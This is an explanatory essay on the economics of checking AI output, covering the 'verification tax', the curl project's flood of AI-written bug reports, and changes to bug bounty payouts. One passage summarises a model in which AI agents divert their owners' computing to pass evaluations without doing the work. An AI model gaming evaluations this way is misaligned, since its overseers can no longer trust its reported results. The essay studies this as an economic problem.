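# What Bug Bounties, Audits and Peer Review Show About the Coming Scarcity of Verification

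## The claim that checking will become scarce, and how checking is paid for

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a piece of work is correct or does what someone intended. Software maintainers check reports of security flaws, auditors check company accounts, and scientists check one another's papers before publication. Artificial intelligence has made it much easier to produce code, legal drafts, research papers and reports of security flaws. Some economists argue that checking will therefore become the limit on how much of this work people can use.

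Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Where somebody has to answer for the result, as in law or medicine, an AI's output is a draft, so the productivity gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft is right. Frey compares two studies. In customer support, where answers are standardised and easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects became about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Both studies used tools much weaker than current models, so the percentages are out of date, but the contrast between work that is easy to check and work that is hard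 to check probably still holds.

Catalini, Hui and Wu make the fullest version of the argument in their February 2026 working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) They argue that economic growth will come to depend on how much machine output people can validate and take responsibility for, rather than on how much intelligence is available.

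### Two costs and four zones

The model places all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Each task has two costs.

The cost to automate task *i* is *i*/*K*, where *K* is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. As *K* grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate.

The cost to verify is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is a wage, *t* is the feedback latency (the time it takes to learn the true outcome), and *S* is the stock of experience that human checkers have built up. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Catalini and colleagues treat the checker as answerable for the outcome during the whole wait, so a slow task is expensive to verify even if reading the file takes only an hour. Experience shortens the effective wait, because an expert can often see where a plan will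 fail before it does. But experts' wages may rise faster than their speed, which would make the best checkers cost more per task.

A firm gives a task to an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little instruction) when the cost to automate it is below the wage. The firm can afford to check the result when the cost to verify it is below a budget *B*, the most the firm will spend on checking. Together, these two conditions sort all work into four zones.

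| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Two quantities summarise the table. The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the fraction of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the fraction that people can afford to check.

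Suppose that agents can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100, that people can afford to check 50, and that 30 tasks are on both lists. The verifiable share is 30% and the gap is 10 points. The Runaway Risk Zone contains the 30 tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 20 tasks that people can afford to check but agents cannot do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the gap can be negative. They use it as a rough gauge of pressure.

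If computing power grows until agents can do all 100 tasks, the gap widens to 50 points and the Runaway Risk Zone grows to 50 tasks. The verifiable share also rises, from 30% to its limit of 50%. So in this model, cheaper machine work never reduces the amount of checked work by itself. The limit falls only if checking becomes more expensive or budgets shrink, and three further claims address these possibilities.

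### Fewer checkers, unchecked deployment and false confidence

Catalini and colleagues call their first further claim the "missing junior loop". People gain experience through work and deliberate practice, and they lose it at a steady rate. In the long run, the stock of experience settles at the amount of work and practice divided by that rate. If work and practice halve, experience eventually halves too, and at a fixed wage every check costs twice as much. If agents take over the routine work on which junior lawyers and programmers used to learn, the economy slowly loses the people who could have checked the agents. Simulated practice could make up for the lost work, but somebody would have to pay for it.

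The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Catalini and colleagues cite payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline after late 2022 in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the same occupations are the most open to working from home. When hiring regressions include both factors, the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Gan's own test on US survey data found no effect on entry-age employment, though the survey doesn't measure hiring. A fall in junior jobs would not cause a shortage of senior checkers until the missing cohort would have reached seniority. Gan describes the prediction of that shortage as untested, which seems right.

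The claim about unchecked deployment is that firms check less when others bear the harm. A firm that pays for its own failures will keep spending on checking until another pound spent saves less than a pound of expected liability. A firm that pays for none of the harm gains nothing from checking, so its checking budget falls to the bare minimum. Catalini and colleagues measure the damage as the volume of agents' work, times the share that nobody has reliably verified, times the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 units of work, half of it is unverified and the departure is a tenth, 50 units are bad. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it. Unlike a steel mill's smoke, which is easy to tell from its steel, bad agent output looks like good output until the feedback arrives.

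The decline in checking may be sudden. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker who decides whether to use an AI and how hard to check its output. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to using it unchecked.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that firms don't necessarily buy too little checking. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI agents that divert some of their owner's computing capacity to a task the owner never wanted, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work behind it. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands, wages rise, and each owner earns less from the extra useful work than it had expected.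 If diversion harms nobody else, firms therefore buy slightly too much verification. If diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, they can buy too much or too little. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, however, does raise welfare in the model. Whether firms check too little thus depends on the size of the harm to outsiders, which neither model estimates from market data.

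The paper's remaining claim is about false confidence. A firm that finds human checkers expensive can have one AI check another, and the price falls as computing gets cheaper. This appears to raise the share of work that the firm can verify. But a checker trained on the same material as the agent is likely to accept the same plausible mistakes, so more errors pass while the firm believes it is protected. The model represents this with a penalty that multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intent. The paper assumes the penalty is "much greater than one" but does not estimate it, which would require tests of real AI checkers.

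### What the model assumes, and whether checking will get cheaper too

Several results do follow from the equations by short proofs. As computing grows, agents become able to do every task, while what people can verify stays limited by their experience. Less junior work lowers the long-run stock of experience. When the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify is wider, agents settle further from human intent for any given amount of oversight. Bigger budgets, more practice and faster feedback each enlarge the set of tasks that people can check.

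However, much of the conclusion is built into the equations. Computing power appears in the cost to automate but not in the basic cost to verify, so the two costs must diverge. The wage, the budget and the growth of computing are inputs. The loss of junior work is an assumption about how firms respond, and the penalty when AI checks AI is also assumed. The discussion of why markets under-price checking is a sketch, with a full treatment promised for a later version.

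Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution, not verification, once a machine can run it against a fixed measure, as with a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code). Under this definition, verification is whatever still needs a person, so it is not very surprising that it depends on scarce human time.

The main objection is that checking may also become cheaper in the ordinary sense. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that preparation can make an answer easier to check. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps with checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player". Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. If he is right, progress will be fastest where checking is least of a problem. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) documents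 a programme of research and engineering in which proof-checking software tested every mathematical claim. Engineers had treated this kind of checking as an overhead for sixty years, but the paper concludes that at the speed of AI it makes up for that overhead and becomes essential to productivity.

Catalini and colleagues concede part of this. They describe a class of "easy verification", such as mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine reached it. In an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini also accepts that good tools can reduce the human burden, much as a cockpit condenses an aircraft's state into signals a pilot can read.

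The whole dispute is over how much of the output machines can check, and Gan has a simple way to combine the two sides. Suppose a machine checks 20% of all output and people have time to check half of the rest. The checked share is 20% plus 40%, or 60%. If output doubles and the number of people stays the same, people can check only 20% of it, so the checked share drops to 40%. If machines can check everything, the share stays at 100% however much output grows.

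Two gaps keep that part below 100%. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes the gap between what people want and what they wrote down as requirements from the gap between the real world and the software's model of it. A proof that a program meets its requirements closes neither. People still have to judge whether the requirements were right and test the program against the world, often at some expense. Machine checking also costs money. In the experiments of *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents that verified their own work at every step cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as agents that did not. The objection is therefore strong for proofs and for code with a precise specification, and much weaker where the question is whether anyone needed that code. How large the mechanical part is in a given line of work is an empirical question, and the markets that already buy checking are a reasonable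 place to look for evidence.

### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

A check can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an alarm about a flaw that does not exist. A false negative is a real flaw that the checker misses. (Writers who have a checker search for valid work, as *NOVA* (2026) does in its mathematical study of discovery by AI, use the labels the other way round, so that a false positive is bad work let through.)

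The share of alarms that are false depends on how common flaws are as well as on how accurate the checker is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a flaw, and a checker catches 90% of the flawed programs but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The checker raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of the alarms are real, and misses five flawed programs. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a flaw, the same checker raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

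A false positive is exposed when someone examines it, but a missed flaw may stay hidden for years or forever. A clean report looks the same whether the checker searched hard or barely searched. Economists call such a service a credence good because the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after using it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes the same point about knowledge work done with AI, where correctness may stay invisible without an expert "even after use". It predicts that the problem will ease where the only thing missing is investment in better evaluation tools.

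*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) applies an argument of the economist George Akerlof to AI, noting that authentic and fraudulent goods sell at the same price if a label cannot distinguish them. A careful checker then struggles to charge more than a careless one. These arguments are theoretical, and regulators' inspections or a checker's reputation may weaken the effect in practice.

### Four ways to pay, and the cost of a valid finding

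Since buyers cannot easily pay for quality, they pay for something else that they can observe.

Under a *fixed fee*, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the checker finds. Company audits work this way, as do many audits of smart contracts (blockchain programs that hold and move assets automatically). The cost is predictable, but a checker who stops early earns just as much. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) warns that a reviewer rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve work without properly checking it.

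*Payment per finding* reverses this. In a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, only the first person to report a given flaw gets the money, as *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains. The buyer pays nothing for fruitless searching, and spending rises and falls with the number of flaws found. But the buyer takes on triage, the first sorting of reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes the usual sequence: a researcher submits a report, reviewers validate it, the vendor repairs the flaw, and the researcher collects the reward. An invalid report earns nothing, but it takes its sender only the effort of writing it, and AI has cut that effort to very little.

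A *shared prize pool* lies between the two. In an audit contest, many reviewers examine one codebase for a limited time and split a sum the buyer sets in advance. This caps what the buyer spends on prizes, but reviewers risk searching for weeks and earning little.

Most peer review is an unpaid duty. Researchers review because their field expects it, or because a conference makes it a condition of submitting a paper. Since there is no pay that rises with demand, more submissions don't automatically attract more reviewers.

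One formula helps in comparing these arrangements. If each report takes *c* hours to examine and a share *p* of reports is valid, each valid finding takes *c*/*p* hours of examination on average. For a maintainer who needs two hours per report, that is four hours when half the reports are valid and forty when one in twenty is. Any reward is an additional cost.

The formula assumes that every report takes equally long to check. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) makes the same assumption in its own model and acknowledges it as a weakness, since rejecting obvious rubbish is quicker than confirming a real flaw. Suppose a valid report takes two hours to check, a worthless one takes fifteen minutes, and one report in twenty is valid. Finding a valid report then takes six and three-quarter hours on average, not the forty that the formula gives. So *c*/*p* is most accurate when false reports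 look real. Language models are likely to produce such reports. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) observes that generation produces plausible output but leaves the checker to establish whether it is reliable.

Even when each valid finding takes little time to check, the total workload can be crushing. A project that receives 200 valid reports a month and spends only two hours checking each one uses 400 hours before anyone starts repairing the flaws and getting the repairs to users. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, struggled first with false reports and then with too many valid ones.

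## The curl project: false reports, then too many true ones

The free data-transfer tool curl is in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations. No company owns the project, and in 2025 its security team had seven members. Stenberg can work on curl full time because companies pay for support, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it.

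In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform where researchers send such reports to software makers. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) account of a talk by Stenberg. For years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that has since paused, so the project itself contributed mostly working hours.

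This worked well for nearly five years. By January 2024 the team had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them as vulnerabilities, about 15%. Another 77 described ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were useless, but Stenberg wrote at the time that they were usually easy to recognise and quick to discard. When the bounty ended on 31 January 2026, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

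### The flood of false reports

Language models made false reports harder to recognise. In December 2023 a user with a decent record on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw. He questioned the reporter, got more invented details, and closed the case that afternoon. A report in May 2025 included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Brockmeier recounts that the debugger session was fake and that the curl function described in the report did not exist.

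Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Reports were arriving at about two a week. By September the team was getting three or four a week, and in one December week it received twelve through HackerOne. Stenberg counted none of those twelve as confirmed in his weekly email of 20 December 2025.

About 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were obvious "AI slop", Stenberg's term for machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist. If 5 reports in 100 are valid, discarding the 20 slop reports raises the confirmation rate only to 5 in 80, or just over 6%, so most of the fall in the confirmation rate must have come from the other reports. Stenberg thinks AI misled many of those reporters too, and that they hid its use better. He also suggests that researchers may have found the easy flaws in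 the first five years, which would have lowered the rate even without AI. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed.

The team tried several filters before it ended the bounty. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, but reporters admitted to using AI only three or four times and then stopped. It banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but that only worries users who have a reputation to lose. Public ridicule helped a little. Stenberg then stopped the payments, accepting that some skilled professionals might leave along with the people who sent weak reports in the hope of getting paid.

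### What it costs to check a report

Stenberg's July 2025 post allows a rough estimate of the time spent checking reports. Each report took three or four people perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes as long as three hours each. At the midpoints, 3.5 people spend 1.75 hours each, or about 6.1 person-hours per report. Dividing that by the confirmation rate gives the checking time per confirmed flaw.

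| Person-hours | Three people, 30 minutes each | Midpoints | Four people, three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per report | 1.5 | 6.1 | 12 |
| Per confirmed flaw, 15% valid | 10 | 41 | 80 |
| Per confirmed flaw, 5% valid | 30 | 122 | 240 |

The midpoint column is probably somewhat high, since Stenberg describes the longer checks as occasional, but the fall from 15% to 5% triples the hours per confirmed flaw in every column. The maintainers' checking time, which the bounty fund did not pay for, also seems to have been worth more than the rewards. At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, 41 hours are worth about $2,050 and 122 hours about $6,100, while the average reward was $1,150.

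Like the *c*/*p* formula, these figures assume constant effort per report, which is doubtful. In the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue" and noted that better reports take more time. If the average report needed three times as much work, a return from 5% to 15% would not reduce the work per confirmed flaw. However, AI-written reports now often include a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw, which reduces the team's work by letting them see it happen. Writing one used to be a difficult part of the reporter's work.

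The same slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including repairs.

### Did ending the rewards improve the reports?

In February 2026 the number of reports fell. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for hosting and discussing code, on the same day it stopped paying for reports. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg left open whether the fall was just a temporary effect of the move, and said that slop had already reached the new inbox.

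curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, because on GitHub the team could not publish rejected reports or label them for later study. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports since the return were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Almost every reporter now used AI. The rejected reports were also more useful, since about 43% of all reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, compared with 19% of those received up to January 2024.

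Stenberg had suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but a comparison he published in January weakens the case for crediting the end of the bounty. HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous four quarters, curl's report volume had risen sharply, while theirs had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. A reward was therefore neither enough to cause a flood nor necessary for one, since someone at Stenberg's February talk described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. It is still unexplained why curl's volume rose so much more than that of other paying projects.

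The evidence that the AI tools improved is stronger, because the same change happened at projects that had no part in curl's decision. When a reader asked on Mastodon what curl had changed, the answer under Stenberg's handle, bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment republished by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier, then about ten a week as slop arrived, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. He said most of the latest reports were correct and the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers. His colleague Greg Kroah-Hartman also dated the switch from slop to real reports to early 2026, in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*.

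Stenberg also asked other maintainers on Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said they did. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had little reason to reply. Still, the 27 included Ruby, one of the paying projects whose volume had been flat in 2025.

Better tools probably explain most of the recovery in quality. Ending the reward may also have helped by giving people with nothing to report less reason to try, but the two changes came within weeks of each other, so curl's figures can't show how much each contributed. The effect on volume is clearer. With no payment on offer, reports fell for a few weeks and then rose to twice their previous rate.

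### Why curl would not charge a fee or ignore suspect reports

Many people advised Stenberg to charge a fee for each submission and refund it if the report was valid. In 2025 he thought this too hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and said that neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the fee. When he ended the bounty, he added that taking payments from many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputes would create more work, and that a fee would deter some people with real findings. He did not rule out charging one later. A refundable fee might well have reduced the number of reports in 2025. It would do less to reduce those of 2026, because reporters who are confident in their findings would expect a refund.

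Other people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that a real flaw endangers users no matter how it was found. Ignoring such flaws would also damage the reputation that brings curl its paying customers, and some maintainers are required by contract to provide secure releases. The advice was also out of date by then, because the invented reports had almost disappeared in the spring.

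An AI-made report from September supports him, since a rule against such reports would have rejected it. On the 15th, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw found with the company's new OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attack needed an unlikely set of conditions, but Stenberg wrote that it was still one of curl's worst in years. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

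Minor flaws are hard to ignore for a different reason. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that security teams use to decide what to update. curl assigns its own entries, but a reporter can appeal a refusal. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that if curl refuses an entry for a real flaw, somebody else will issue it.

Code contributions had been easier to filter. In January 2026 Stenberg wrote that nobody needed to look at a proposed change until it had passed some 200 automated jobs. Those jobs can reject code that breaks something, but they can't show whether a strange combination of settings puts users at risk. Even for code, the jobs later proved to be not enough. By October AI-assisted contributions had increased steeply, some from people who apparently didn't understand their own changes, and curl limited each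 contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### From one report a day to ten

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. On one public holiday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier the project had taken two months to receive that many, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. He was spending almost all his working time verifying claims, judging their importance, writing repairs, finding out when each flaw had entered the code and drafting public notices, so new features and other people's contributions had to wait. He already worked about 50 hours a week and was now working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

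The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address anyway, and he ignored the message. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. There was no emergency, and the maintainers had time again to review contributions and work on neglected code. He had promised to keep serving paying customers during the pause, which might have persuaded worried companies to buy support, but none did. The companies that depend on curl evidently did not value a month of checking enough to pay for it, though they may have expected the work to resume in August, as it did.

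Reports were still rather infrequent in mid-August, but by early September the team had a long queue again, as Stenberg had feared. Most of it came from Aisle, a security company whose engineers had been examining curl with their own AI tools. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the company found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other person or group has ever found in curl. Stenberg has only praise for Aisle, whose staff check their findings before sending them and have written several dozen changes to curl themselves.

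A week before the 14 October release, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that it would fix 22 flaws, including the serious one from Anthropic. A single Aisle audit had produced 24 catalogue entries, 18 of which were published on the day of the release. So most of the flaws fixed that day seem to have come from one company that had a working relationship with the maintainers, rather than from the crowd that a bounty is meant to attract.

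Within days of the release, about ten reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. At 6.1 person-hours each, 70 reports a week would take about 430 person-hours, regardless of how many were valid. If 15% were valid, the team would also have ten or eleven confirmed flaws to repair and announce each week.

If Stenberg gives 50 hours a week and each of six colleagues gives three, the team has 68 hours, enough for about eleven reports at the midpoint estimate of six hours each. That would have comfortably covered the three or four reports a week of 2025 and just about covered the seven or more of May 2026, but it falls far short of 70 a week, or ten a day. Even at the table's lowest estimate, 1.5 hours per report, 70 reports need 105 hours. Stenberg actually spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing reports, so the average report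 probably got much less than six hours, or some had to wait. The rate of ten a day also lasted only days.

### Minor flaws in public, and a higher bar

Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub. High and critical flaws stay private until a fix is ready. In recent years, over 90% of submissions could quickly be judged to be below high severity, so the change covers nearly all the work. Stenberg acknowledges that it doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work and, in particular, that outsiders will examine fixes earlier. Researchers with AI tools had been searching each batch of fixes curl published for mistakes and omissions, and he would rather they did this before a release.

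The drawback for users is that attackers can read about a minor flaw for somewhat longer before the fixed version is released. Someone might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

The team also raised the threshold for calling something a vulnerability. AI tools can try huge numbers of combinations of curl's options, and some of the flaws they find require a sequence of steps that no real application would take. curl now treats more of these as ordinary bugs, which saves the maintainers from writing public notices and security teams elsewhere from reacting to them. Because the confirmation rate depends partly on this threshold, rates from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

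The new threshold soon had a large test. After the September flaw, curl enrolled in Anthropic's scanning programme, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg posted them on GitHub over several days to soften the blow. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| curl's assessment | Findings | Share |
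|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, a far better result than that of the 2025 reports. It was much less reliable at identifying which problems mattered for security. The 11% is below curl's average for 2026, partly because of the higher threshold. The finding that was completely wrong proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

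Several findings came with a suggested fix. A few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix from scratch. Users had never run into many of the bugs. On 14 November 2026, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that the team had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its December release. Four days later, eleven of the scanner's bugs were still unfixed, and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

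## Bug bounty payouts at companies and platforms

Large companies receive the same kind of AI-assisted reports as curl, but they have full-time engineers to check them and budgets for rewards. In 2026 some paid out more than ever, while others lowered their rewards. Several programmes for open-source software stopped paying.

### How a company prices a flaw

A reward usually depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw and on how important the affected system is. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, reproduce Google's price lists from before and after July 2024, when the company raised its rewards. These are some of the maximums:

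| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive services | Ordinary services | Low-priority services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands on Google's servers | $31,337, then $101,010 | $31,337, then $75,000 | $1,337–5,000, unchanged |
| Running code in a logged-in user's browser or app | $7,500, then $20,000 | $3,133.70, then $10,000 | $100, then $200 |

On the newer list, Google pays a hundred times more for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a user's browser if it is in one of the most sensitive services rather than one of the least important. Reviewers pay less than the maximum if the flaw is hard to exploit, and may add a bonus for a good report. Before the increase, Google paid an average of about $1,500 per confirmed bug.

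Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so the value of a finding also depends on how many other people can make it. Suppose a flaw pays $2,000 and ten researchers with similar AI tools find it in the same week. If each is equally likely to be first, each can expect $200 on average. The rule limits the company's spending to one reward, but its triage staff still have to read all ten reports and recognise nine of them as duplicates.

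*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a reward that rises over time because each new bug is harder to find. After time *t* the reward is *R*₀ + *εt*, where *R*₀ is the starting amount and *ε* is a fixed increase per unit of time. A researcher who has found a bug can earn more by waiting to report it, but gets nothing if someone else reports it first. When many people have the same tools, someone else is likely to report first, so waiting makes less sense and bugs that are easy to find attract a rush of near-identical reports.

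### Record totals and cheaper routine findings

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, its highest total so far, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. With the figures that Microsoft (2025) and Digitpatrox give for the two years before, it becomes clear that the number of researchers grew much faster than the money:

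| Year to June | Total paid | Researchers paid | Average per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16.6 million | 343 | $48,400 |
| 2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,400 |
| 2026 | $20 million | 562 | $35,600 |

Microsoft's eligible reports rose from 1,469 to 2,531 in the latest year, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026). The average payout per report therefore also fell, from about $11,600 to $7,900.

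The average payout could have fallen without Microsoft cutting its prices. During the year it began to reward flaws that its programmes had not covered before, such as those in third-party components, and it paid about $800,000 for some 300 reports of these. Leaving them out raises the average only to about $8,600, so most of the fall has another cause. Perhaps a larger share of the reports described less serious flaws, as one would expect if AI tools were helping more people to find such flaws.

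HackerOne's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that payouts to researchers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that growth sped up in the third quarter. Kara Sprague, the chief executive, gave these figures in the interview, but she expects routine findings to earn less because programmes have little reason to pay people for bugs that automated tools can find. In a HackerOne survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. The 26% rise is in total payouts, so it doesn't show how much was paid for each finding. HackerOne also has an interest in describing bounties as healthy, because its business depends on them.

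OpenAI raised its bug bounty payouts in November. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI had raised the ceiling from $20,000 to $100,000 before then, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The larger change in November was to the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, whose midpoints more than quadrupled on average. So the rarest findings were not the only ones to gain value at OpenAI, although the increase left out low-severity flaws.

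Google cut its rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser and then partly reversed the cuts. In October it quadrupled the base rates for memory safety flaws, in which a program misuses the computer's memory, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). The increase is concentrated on complex flaws of this type, which suggests that Google had cut rewards too deeply for the flaws it still needed outsiders to find.

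### Paying more for reports that are easy to check

GitHub (2026) changed its bounty payouts and its rules for taking part on 27 July. It responded to a growing queue by splitting its programme into a public one and an invitation-only one for researchers with a record of good work.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
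| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

Meeting the requirement in any one row is enough for an invitation. GitHub's public rewards are at most half what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), and a critical flaw used to earn at least $20,000.

A newcomer who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000 for work that would have earned an invited researcher $30,000. The newcomer in effect gives up $22,000 to show that their reports are worth reading. Many people had urged curl to charge a refundable fee for each report, which would have served a similar purpose. GitHub's approach requires no upfront payment and no system for collecting fees. But it pays the least to people who make a serious discovery early in their careers, and they may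 take it elsewhere.

GitHub also limits newcomers to four reports until their HackerOne score is high enough. This should stop one person from sending fifty speculative reports in a week, but it would do less against someone who opens new accounts, as people did to get around curl's bans.

Earlier in the year, GitHub had told researchers that one well-researched finding was worth more than ten speculative ones, in both money and reputation. It began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and giving branded merchandise instead of cash for findings of little security importance, according to daily.dev. Researchers could still use AI if a person validated the result before submitting it. The price cuts in July suggest that these measures had not shortened the queue enough.

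Microsoft has also tied its rewards to how easily its engineers can check a report. Since 20 October, Microsoft (2026) has graded each report as complete or not complete, and complete ones can earn more. A complete report must include steps for reproducing the flaw, a minimal demonstration, the affected version, the conditions an attack requires and, as far as possible, an analysis of the cause. Microsoft judges only the first submission, so details that a researcher adds later don't count towards the grade. OpenAI's increase is similar in that it multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports.

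These rules move part of the checking time, *c* in the *c*/*p* formula, from the company to the sender. If one report in twenty is valid and a demonstration cuts the average check from two hours to half an hour, the time spent per valid finding falls from forty hours to ten. The saving depends on the demonstration being genuine. A reviewer can run a script and watch what happens, but the faked debugger session that curl received would have looked like complete evidence to anyone who only read it. Microsoft's rule is too recent to have shown any effect on the company's workload.

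### How unevenly researchers earn

Microsoft's average of $35,600 per researcher excludes everyone who searched and earned nothing. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's programme never report a bug that Google confirms. Between January 2023 and December 2024, 487 researchers succeeded in the main programme and found 957 vulnerabilities, about two each. At the average payments of the time, that comes to less than $5,000 per successful researcher over the two years, excluding grants and special events.

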